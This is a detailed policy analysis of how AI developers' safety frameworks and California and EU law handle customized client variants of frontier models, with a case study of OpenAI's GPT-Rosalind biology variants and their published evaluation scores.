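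Neither trigger in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy would have caught many client variants. A variant was even less likely to reach the fourfold increase in effective compute than the doubling in OpenAI's 2023 policy. The six-month trigger did count fine-tuning, but only what had accumulated since the last assessment. If Anthropic had tested a parent model in January and spent February training it on a client's chemistry data, one month would have counted toward the six.

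Version 3.4 has neither trigger. Anthropic instead promises an analysis outside the usual schedule when it publicly deploys a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The rule has three weaknesses for client variants. It applies to public deployment, a term whose meaning is uncertain. It depends on Anthropic's own determination, with no numerical threshold that an outsider could check. It also compares the variant with every model Anthropic has publicly analysed, whereas a client would naturally compare it with its parent model.

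Suppose Anthropic's newest model scores 80 on a test of dangerous chemistry and an older one scores 50. A client orders a variant of the older model, and extra training raises its score to 75. The variant is far more capable than its parent, but the rule does not apply because Anthropic has already analysed a more capable model. This makes sense if the variant has the same safeguards as the newest model, since the public can already use a more capable model with those safeguards. It makes much less sense if Anthropic has lifted the filters for the client, because the analysis of the newest model relies on protections that the variant lacks.

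Another passage covers that gap better. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy deviations. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If a report stated that filters screen all traffic, giving a new client an unfiltered variant would be a deviation. But exempting another vetted user would not be one if the report already mentioned such exemptions. Anthropic would generally report a deviation in a later Risk Report, by which time the client might have had the variant for months.

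For models in scope, Anthropic expects to analyse similar ones together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". In effect, a variant could inherit its parent's assessment. This is broader than OpenAI's footnote 6, which applies only when the parent is below the High threshold, because Anthropic could group a variant with its parent however dangerous the parent is. It is also stricter in one respect, because Anthropic has to justify the grouping. That would be easier for a variant that differs from its parent only in tone than for one trained on ten years of laboratory notebooks.

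Anthropic has recommended a firmer rule for the law than it has adopted for itself. In its December 2025 announcement, it called for federal legislation that would require developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". Continued pretraining for a client fits that description well. On its Transparency Hub, the company promises a card or an addendum with each new model family, but a client variant is hardly a new family.

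### Checks by calendar and checks by variant

The Risk Report, due every three to six months, is what remains of the old timetable. It is a scheduled check that happens whether or not anything has changed. Checking each variant would instead mean assessing a particular model when someone makes it, ideally before the client receives it. The two kinds of check find different things, so a promise to do one shouldn't reassure a client who needs the other.

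Re-evaluating models on a regular schedule is a good way to catch changes that nobody planned. Users discover better prompts, other companies release better tools, and researchers find training methods that make an old model more capable. No single event marks the point at which the model has become dangerous, so a developer that waits for one may wait too long. The main advantage of regular re-evaluation over a rule based on "significantly more capable" models is that nobody has to suspect a problem first.

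Periodic reporting is much worse at finding a sudden change in one copy of a model. Even if a generous reading of the scope clause means that Anthropic's reports cover client variants, a report will miss a variant that a client receives just after its cut-off date. That report may come out 30 days after the cut-off, and the next one up to six months later, so the client could use the variant for about seven months before Anthropic publishes an assessment that includes it. A client that needed the model for a four-month project would have finished with it by then.

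At each scheduled evaluation, evaluators will probably test the strongest general models with the best methods they have. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic set the standard for this testing as matching the expected efforts of potential adversaries. That is sensible for misuse, but a client may have better material than any adversary could get. The drug company's failed experiments would not be in the evaluators' training set unless Anthropic put them there. Evaluators could try every known fine-tuning method in a six-monthly test of the parent model and still learn little about a variant trained on data that only one company owns.

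Testing each variant before delivery would solve these problems but miss later changes. A variant that passes in January may be connected to a better planning tool in June, and nobody will test it again if delivery was the only trigger. Testing each variant is also expensive, and realistic only for those that the developer's own staff build.

It would be sensible to screen each variant with a short automated test before delivery, fully assess those that are noticeably more capable than their parent models, and reassess all variants on a schedule to catch slow changes. OpenAI's "light touch" evaluations could serve as the short test, though the company has not promised to use them that way. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no equivalent. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it tests new models thoroughly before release and runs evaluations at defined intervals, but that statement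 leaves open whether a client's copy counts as a new model.

### Weaker safeguards for trusted clients

Anthropic is much clearer about trusted clients than about variants. Its policy allows trusted clients exemptions from its classifiers, the automated filters on a model's use, and Anthropic confirms in a report on these protections that some users already have exemptions. The parent model's capability evaluation still holds for these users, but any finding about misuse that relied on the classifiers does not.

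Anthropic's account of how it chooses these users has changed a little. In October 2024, it planned to examine a partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, and called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning a protection that makes up for one it has relaxed. In the later report on its protections, Anthropic describes checking by hand whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with the company's policies, and how good its information security is. The security check is a valuable addition because a stranger could get the same unfiltered access through an honest laboratory with careless passwords.

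All of these checks are about the client. One hospital might want an unfiltered general model, and another might want an unfiltered model with extra training in virology. The checks could give the same result for both, although the second model could do more damage if it leaked. Anthropic would have to test the model as well to distinguish the two cases.

Version 2.0 was more explicit about what had to replace the missing safeguards. For general access, Anthropic had to show that its protections could withstand intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it had to combine access controls with monitoring. Under that rule, the drug company's request to keep its usage logs on its own servers would have been a serious obstacle, unless Anthropic accepted the company's own monitoring as a substitute. In version 3.4, the exemption remains in the list of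 planned protections, but the rule on access controls and monitoring appears only in the change log. Anthropic now has more room to decide what makes up for an exemption, though it could hardly grant exemptions freely because it promises to keep measures "equally or more robust" over time.

Anthropic's safeguards restrict both plainly harmful cybersecurity work, such as writing ransomware, and work with honest uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program to use selected models for the restricted work. Anthropic says Project Glasswing let its launch partners use Mythos Preview for defensive security, and let over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use it to scan their systems. These access arrangements do not by themselves involve a separately trained model. They also differ from the exceptions to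 its usage policy that Anthropic makes for some governments, which concern which uses are allowed.

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being the person who approves client variants. The officer reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy and approves relevant deployment decisions on the basis of Anthropic's risk assessments. The officer would probably review a large contract for a client variant. But Anthropic doesn't define "major", and a contract's dollar value is a bad measure of danger. A bank's contract for a customer-service model might be worth a hundred times more than a small biotechnology company's contract for an unfiltered chemistry model.

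The policy does not require the board of directors to approve such a contract. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of the directors) must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks. Version 3.4 also has no specific rule for models that run on a partner's cloud. A partnership to host Claude would presumably be a major contract, and the officer would have to decide what the policy requires of the host.

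### Confidential contracts in a Risk Report

Even if a client variant is in scope, the public version of a Risk Report may not mention it. Anthropic's legal reasons for redacting a report include national security restrictions and contractual obligations to third parties. A client may therefore be able to keep its variant out of the public version by contract.

Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief justification. This helps outsiders a little. If Anthropic said it had removed a passage because of a contract, they would learn that a third party was involved, but not who it was or whether the passage concerned a customized model or something unrelated, such as a data centre lease.

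Within the company, Anthropic shares completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. In July, it narrowed this group from all staff with regular clearance, explaining that some information was both important for assessing risk and too sensitive to share so widely. Information about classified government work could easily meet both conditions.

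External reviewers would see nearly everything too, except what the law forbids Anthropic to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. But Anthropic only has to commission a full external review when a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. GovAI considers Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This is especially true for a variant that only Anthropic and one client have used.

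### Google DeepMind and the companies that host or tune models

METR's December 2025 comparison of developers' frameworks used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published updated and fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of AI companies' safety practices. METR's counts are therefore a guide to what was common in December 2025, but they can't establish what any of these three companies promises now.

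METR counts the frameworks with provisions on when to evaluate models, but it does not separate those that set a regular schedule from those that require a check of each variant. The count therefore does not show whether Google DeepMind evaluates a model again when a customer tunes it on Google's cloud, or when Google DeepMind supplies a model to a government. To find out, a Google client would need to check whether the current framework requires a new evaluation when a model changes after release, and whether a tuned copy counts as the "model".

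The Future of Life Institute also found that the updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Both omissions matter more for variants than for flagship models. A new flagship clearly calls for testing however the policy is worded, but it is hard to judge whether a tuned copy has changed enough to need it. Without a threshold or a named decision-maker, the client cannot tell whether the copy should be tested or whom to ask.

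Amazon and Microsoft build their own models and also host other developers' models, which customers can tune. If a customer tunes another company's model on Amazon's cloud, both that company's framework and Amazon's might be relevant. The developer evaluated the original model but may know nothing about the tuning, while Amazon can see that the model was tuned but may not have the developer's test results. Each could believe the other was responsible for assessing the tuned model. The natural place to assign that responsibility is the contract between them, but such contracts are rarely public.

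Amazon's commitment to train its models to withstand malicious fine-tuning, which METR quotes, addresses part of the problem. The protection is built into the parent model, so it works without anyone having to assess each customized copy. But it is aimed at customers who want to strip out the safeguards, and it may not help at all when an honest customer's data happens to teach the model something dangerous.

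NVIDIA's planned limits on at-will fine-tuning in its own customization tool would apply at an earlier stage, by restricting what customers can make. This too could spare the company from assessing each variant, if the limits are tight enough to exclude dangerous ones. Limiting the amount of training would be a poor choice, because compute is a poor measure of a variant's risk. A limit on subject matter would be more useful, though harder to enforce.

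Cohere and Mistral both sell customized models to businesses. Cohere has published a Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, which is among the twelve that METR compared. Mistral had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies, but in late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. A Mistral client at that time had no published statement of which models a framework would cover, and would have had to rely on its contract and on European law.

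In the table, "says so" means the developer addresses the question in its policy, "can be inferred" means the answer follows from a more general clause, and "silent" means the policy has no relevant clause. A dash means the question is left open, not that the policy is silent.

| Developer and policy | Are client variants in scope? | What triggers re-assessment? | Are fine-tuned or client variants named? | May trusted clients have weaker safeguards, and who approves? |
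|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Can be inferred: any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing report addresses | Says so: changed deployment conditions that outdate existing reports, or unexpectedly large gains | Says so for fine-tuned models (footnote 6); silent on client variants | Says so: access may vary by customer. Approval can be inferred: leadership decides on deployments |
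| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Can be inferred: externally deployed models that meet the legal definitions, with no exemption for small deployments | Says so: material change in capabilities through "further post-training", for models under the EU AI Act | Can be inferred for fine-tuned models, from "further post-training"; silent on client variants | — |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Can be inferred, with doubt: "all publicly deployed models" | Says so: public deployment of a model "significantly more capable" than all those already analysed | Silent: the nearest clause allows joint analysis of similar models | Says so: exemptions from classifiers. Approval can be inferred: the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts |
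| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | — (covers "frontier models") | — | — | — |
| Amazon | — | — | Says so for customers' fine-tuning: models trained to withstand malicious use of it | — |
| NVIDIA | — | — | Says so for customers' fine-tuning: planned limits in its customization tool | — |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere, Meta, xAI | — | — | — | — |
| Mistral | No published framework in late 2025 | No published framework in late 2025 | No published framework in late 2025 | No published framework in late 2025 |

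## What the law requires when a model is modified

California and the European Union both regulate variants that a developer makes for its clients. In California, the developer may have to publish a report on a variant, but it largely decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need one. In the EU, such a variant is legally a version of its parent model, and the developer has to account for it in the parent's report. A regulator sees the full report, while the public sees at most a summary. A client that tunes a model itself will rarely have to produce a report under either law.

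### Fine-tuning and California's compute threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so the operations used to train a model also count toward the total for a variant of it.

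Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses another 10^23 to tune a variant for a client. The variant's total is 3.001 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model even though the tuning added very little compute. Tuning can also push a smaller model over the threshold. A parent model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, but tuning it with another 10^24 would bring the variant's total to 1.005 × 10^26.

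The definition of a foundation model requires a model "designed for generality of output", so a developer might argue that a very narrow variant no longer qualifies. That argument could work for a model that only sorts chemical orders, but it is weak for most client variants, which can still write code and answer questions about history.

If the client instead tunes its own copy using, say, 10^23 operations, it doesn't seem to qualify as a frontier developer, which is someone who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The original developer's duties concern the models it deploys, and it deployed only the original model. If the client uses the developer's fine-tuning service, however, the developer makes the tuned model available to the client and so arguably deploys that model too.

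### Reports on "substantially modified" versions

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can include all of this in a system card.

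Under California law, supplying a model to even one client counts as deployment, because the law sets no minimum number of users. A developer deploys a frontier model as soon as it lets "a third party" use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. The law makes an exception if the third party receives the model primarily to develop or evaluate it. This exception would probably cover the drug company from the earlier example while it tested its variant for a month, but not once its chemists were using the model for ordinary work.

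The act does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in its framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a report. This lets developers write their own test, which is understandable because no single number would work for both a virology variant and a call-centre variant. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as its framework under the act, never uses the phrase. Its closest passage, on capabilities that change through further post-training, covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. An OpenAI client therefore can't tell from the framework how large a change would lead the company to publish a report. Anthropic's clients would look for the test in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

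A court would be unlikely to read the act as treating every variant as a "new frontier model", which needs a report however small the change. Under that reading, every fine-tuned copy of a frontier model would need a report, and the rule on substantially modified versions would have no purpose.

It is also unclear whether removing a filter substantially modifies a model. The weights stay the same, but the risk may rise a lot, and the act is about catastrophic risk. Either way, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model, and this requirement is not limited to substantially modified versions. The developer might therefore have to review the drug company's variant internally without having to publish anything about it.

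If the developer publishes a report, it may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state. The act requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but not of the risks from client deployments.

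Employees are another possible source of information. A developer may not enter into a contract, including a client contract with a confidentiality clause, that prevents staff who work on critical safety risks from reporting a suspected violation to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. This risk of a penalty gives developers some reason to keep their test for substantial modification vague.

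### One model with many versions

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must assess and reduce such a model's risks throughout the model's lifecycle.

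A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model, even if the purpose is specialization. If OpenAI's staff spent several weeks training a model on a client's data, the result would be another version of the parent model.

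A variant is in scope if its parent model is, so a developer cannot argue that the modification is too small for the variant to count as a frontier model. However, the variant does not automatically get its own assessment or report.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses model versions in its safety and security chapter. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Under the chapter's glossary, one model may have versions "fine-tuned for different purposes", versions with different tools and versions with different safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

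An unfiltered chemistry variant of a developer's best model fits this description well. An unfiltered variant of an older model is not on the list, but the list is only a minimum, so the developer should still include the variant if it adds to the systemic risk.

The Code is clearer about disclosure to the regulator. A signatory must describe in its Model Report the versions that it makes available or that anyone uses, including how their safeguards and systemic risks differ. None of the company policies in the previous sections requires a record of client variants so directly. A signatory could probably describe a hundred similar customer-service variants together, but it would find it hard to justify leaving out a variant whose filters had been removed.

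A model can also be on the EU market with only one customer. In the guidelines, the European Commission lists copying a model onto "a customer's own infrastructure" as one way of placing it on the market. The rules can also apply to developers outside the EU because of what their clients do. If an American client builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the model's developer counts as having placed the model on the EU market, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded such use.

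### When the parent's report must change

The Code requires every signatory to update its Model Report when something materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks, the same ground that OpenAI's framework uses. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools, and changes in how people use the model. If the cause is a deliberate change that the company will put on the market, the company must first complete a full risk assessment and update the report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must carry out the process before a new release or "a significant update of an existing one".

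This is the strictest timing rule so far for a client variant. If the parent model's report relied on safeguards that the drug company's variant lacks, the developer would have to reassess the risks before delivering that variant. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, by contrast, the first published assessment could come months after delivery. A bank's variant with all the original safeguards would probably need no update.

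The Code allows the developer to reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For example, the developer might reuse its assessment of cyberattack risks and redo only its assessment of chemical risks.

Signatories must also run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's lifecycle. The Code suggests defining these points by criteria such as time, training compute, user access or the model's tools. This requirement is firmer than OpenAI's wording on its "light touch" evaluations. But the company chooses the trigger points, and they need not include a fine-tuning run for one client.

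A company can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose safety it has already established. It then doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or make the six-monthly update that the Code otherwise requires for the company's most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that such a model also doesn't need independent outside evaluators. Other models need them unless the company cannot secure any after reasonable efforts.

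The developer must justify the comparison in its Model Report, and for this purpose the Code treats each version as a separate model. A developer shouldn't claim the exemption for the drug company's variant just because the general model qualifies. It would have to compare the variant itself with the reference model, and the missing safeguards would make that comparison difficult. The bank's variant looks like a much better candidate for the exemption.

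The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, receives the Model Report when the model goes on the market and any updates within five business days of their approval. It sees the full text, except for redactions required by national security laws. A company acting in good faith may deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The public gets only a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore report a variant to the AI Office without any public disclosure.

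### When the client becomes the provider

A client that makes the modifications itself can become the provider of the modified model, but this is very unlikely. The European Commission counts the client as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

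For a parent model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for a client to become a provider is 10^26 operations. A client's run of 10^23 operations reaches 0.1% of that.

Training typically takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for each token of data. Training a trillion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, as much as OpenAI added for Harvey, would therefore take about 6 × 10^22 operations. Reaching the threshold would take about 17 trillion tokens, far more than a drug company's notebooks could contain.

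The cutoff is much lower if the client cannot be expected to know the parent model's compute and cannot estimate it. It is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a parent with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| What the client knows about the parent | Line for becoming a provider | A run of 10^23 operations as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
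| Trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 0.1% |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^22 | 300% |

A client that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify our example parent exceeds the threshold if it doesn't know the parent's compute, but reaches only 5% of the threshold that applies if it does. A developer could therefore relieve the client of a provider's duties just by telling it the parent's compute.

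Compute is only an indicator, so a small modification could in theory make a client the provider. For instance, training a model to stop refusing requests might take very little compute and significantly change its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third threshold as the test itself. It says modifiers are expected to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and a client would reasonably rely on that.

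A client whose changes to a systemic-risk model crossed the threshold would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties of a provider of such a model. Its technical documentation would need to cover only the modification. The original developer would keep its own duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another law firm's summary, notes that both companies may then have to comply.

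When a modification falls below the threshold, it is less clear who must assess the client's version. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. That suggests it expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller ones. This is reasonable for ordinary business data, but a small training run on rare virology data could have effects the original provider didn't foresee, and the client would have no duty as a provider to check.

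It also matters who counts as the modifier. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this depends on the circumstances, and control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a model is fine-tuned through an API (an online interface to a model that the developer hosts). On OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the customer chooses the data but OpenAI keeps the weights. OpenAI might therefore be the legal modifier, and in that case the customers' models would be versions of OpenAI's own models. A client that downloads a model's weights and trains them on its own machines is much more clearly the modifier.

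### Variants for security agencies

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI system is a whole product, such as an analyst's search tool that contains a model. The exclusion does not mention general-purpose models, which the act regulates separately.

On a literal reading, the rules for models therefore still apply to a variant inside an excluded system. The guidelines give this reading some support by quoting a recital (an explanatory passage) under which the rules for models still apply when a model is part of a system. The main argument against it is that the AI Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security. A ministry could argue that a duty to describe its secret variant to the AI Office interferes with those powers.

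The dispute concerns only the variant. If the parent model is also on the civilian market, its provider must still submit a Model Report on it. The Code's allowance for redactions under national security law suggests that its drafters expected some reports to touch on secret work. The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion, so a system that a security agency shares with an ordinary police force would not qualify.

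A variant that only an American agency uses in the United States is not on the EU market. But the Code asks for a description of versions available on the market "and/or used", without limiting use to Europe. A company that took this literally would mention the variant in the parent model's report and redact whatever American law required. A company could instead argue that a version unavailable in Europe is irrelevant to European risks, though that argument seems weaker if someone could steal the weights.

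California's act has no general exclusion for national security work, but three provisions have a similar effect in some cases. First, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer would not have to count an agency's lawful use of a variant as a risk, though it would still have to consider theft or misuse by an insider. Second, the developer can redact information to protect national security. Third, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity.

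If an agency's contract forbids the developer to disclose that a variant exists, the contract overrides the duty to publish. It would not normally override the developer's duty to follow its own framework, because a developer can assess a variant without disclosing it. The provision covers only contracts with federal entities, so a private defence contractor or a foreign ministry could not use it to keep a variant out of a transparency report.

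### The laws in December 2026

California's act has been in force since January 1, 2026. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Substantially modified" is not among them, so the review may leave that phrase vague. The first official summaries of safety incidents and employee reports are due from January 1, 2027. Enforcing the act against a client variant would be difficult in any case, because the Attorney General would first have to learn that the variant existed.

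The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. The Commission's guidelines and FAQ are the main official guidance on modified models. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission expects more clients to become providers as they use more compute for modifications, and it may change the one-third rule.

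New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered one kind of modified model, a model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. New York later brought the act closer to California's law, so the final text may differ. A client should check whether that text and Illinois's SB 315 count later training towards the compute threshold, and whether they require a separate report for a modified version.

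## Specialized variants with published safety assessments

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized variant for biology and drug discovery, has one of the fullest published safety assessments of any customized model. OpenAI released the first version to qualified enterprise customers in the US in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The next version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, came out on June 3 with its own ten-page card, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

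OpenAI further trained GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, on life sciences data. It also trained the variant not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so the customization changed both the model's capabilities and its refusal behavior. OpenAI handled each area of its Preparedness Framework differently. It reran the biological and chemical evaluations and published the scores. For cybersecurity, it published a finding but no scores, and for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), it relied on the assessment of GPT-5.5.

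### Biology scores beside the parent's

OpenAI ran six tests on the variant and set the results beside those of the parent model.

| Test | Task | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fix errors in published laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished protocols that depend on hands-on experience | 53.31% | 44.1% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer obscure questions about the stages of making a biological threat | 81.1% | 78.3% |
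| Multi-select virology | Find the causes of failed virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Protein binding | Pick out the protein variant that works from five similar ones | 3.13% | 0.4% |
| DNA design | Design DNA that binds strongly to certain proteins | 13.64% | 13.82% |

OpenAI writes that the variant matched or beat its parent on every test except virology, but its tables show the variant slightly behind on two others. The gaps are about one question out of 108 on ProtocolQA and one task out of 550 on DNA design, so OpenAI may have counted both as ties.

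The variant gained 9 points on TroubleshootingBench, a test of dangerous capability. This was the largest improvement in the card. On the four tests that OpenAI used to measure the variant's usefulness to scientists, the gains ranged from 1.2 points in genomics to 7.4 points in predicting how changes to a protocol affect an experiment. OpenAI had trained the model to help with legitimate laboratory work, but the gain on TroubleshootingBench isn't very surprising, since vaccine and weapons experiments can fail for the same reasons. It does mean that GPT-5.5's score would have been a poor substitute for a new test.

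The new scores did not change the classification. OpenAI treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, like its parent, and found it below Critical. The protein and DNA tests bear on the Critical classification. The levels OpenAI considered worrying were 50% on protein binding and, on DNA, an 80% win rate against a freely available design program. By August, OpenAI had changed these levels to 30% and 90%, but the variant scored far below both the old and new levels.

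OpenAI says the variant did worse on these evaluations than GPT-5.5 Pro because it did not specifically train the variant on virology or on creating biological threats. GPT-5.5 Pro is a setting of GPT-5.5 that uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer. OpenAI's explanation fits the virology scores but not TroubleshootingBench, where the variant beat GPT-5.5 Pro by almost 4 points. Leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data seems to have limited what the model learned about that subject, while its general laboratory skill still improved.

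### The reason for inheriting the self-improvement finding

GPT-5.5 had not reached High in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI argues that the extra biology data was unrelated to that area. This argument is consistent with reading footnote 6 of the Preparedness Framework area by area.

I think the conclusion is right, but the scores in the card support it better than the stated reason does. If the training had made the model more capable in general, we would expect it to improve on all six biology tests, but three scores stayed flat or fell, including virology, which is much closer to the training data than AI research is. Training that had such uneven effects within biology is unlikely to have made the model much better at AI research.

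The stated reason is weaker because "unrelated" describes the subject of the data, not the skills involved. Much of modern biology is programming and statistics. The genomics test in the card requires a model to plan an analysis, check the quality of the data, build a statistical model and correct mistakes, and much machine learning work involves the same tasks. The overlap can be even larger, as in a test by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, that requires a model to rebuild a biological AI tool from the scientific paper about it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Training a variant to do this well would improve it at both biology and AI research.

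GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained only 1.2 points on the genomics test, so the overlap probably made little difference to this model. A short test of AI research skills would have confirmed whether it did, and would have been especially useful if GPT-5.5 was only just below the High threshold. The Rosalind card does not include GPT-5.5's margin below that threshold.

The cybersecurity finding is harder to assess. OpenAI reports that the variant's abilities were at or below the level of GPT-5.5, which suggests that someone measured them. But it says it omitted results from areas outside biology because the variant's capabilities there were comparable to the parent's. Readers have to take this on trust, although two rows in a table would have been enough to show it.

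OpenAI will also be unable to use its argument about AI self-improvement to classify some later variants as below High. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold in that area, according to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If OpenAI trained a biology variant of Astra on data unrelated to self-improvement, the same reasoning would imply that the variant was also High and needed matching safeguards. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, stayed below High, so OpenAI could still apply that finding to Sol's variants.

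### Access conditions in place of filters

OpenAI calls its vetting of customers the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The company's widely available flagship models have automated monitors that can block unsafe output as the model produces it, but OpenAI turned that blocking off for this variant. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's trained refusals in cybersecurity.

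To get access, an organization must show OpenAI that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, proper governance, and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI also verifies that private applicants are real businesses and runs compliance checks on them. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work in areas such as biodefence and public health. Once approved, a customer must restrict the model to staff who need it, guard against misuse by insiders, and remove people's access when they no longer need it.

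OpenAI still monitors for misuse after the fact, using automated classifiers, account signals, information from customers and, where available, specialist review. It can also revoke access. However, the review depends on how the customer has deployed the model and what information OpenAI receives.

The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal committee, approved this plan. The card describes the safeguards but gives no results on how well they work, such as how often the model refuses weapons requests or how quickly reviewers catch misuse. This omission is significant because the biology scores rose and OpenAI removed the blocking filters. The number of customers has also grown since, which makes the safeguards harder to maintain because they consist mostly of checking customers. In September 2026, OpenAI ended the preview and made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide to eligible organizations,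 according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the effect of refusals on scores

OpenAI did no extra training for the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but differs in which requests it answers and who may use it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). In effect, OpenAI released one model with two levels of safeguards, presumably using instructions or settings to change which requests it answers.

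GPT-Rosalind-6 is the easiest case for an inherited assessment because its weights are identical to the original model's. OpenAI still published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), with sections on eight biological tests, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI classified the variant as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, the same cybersecurity level as Astra.

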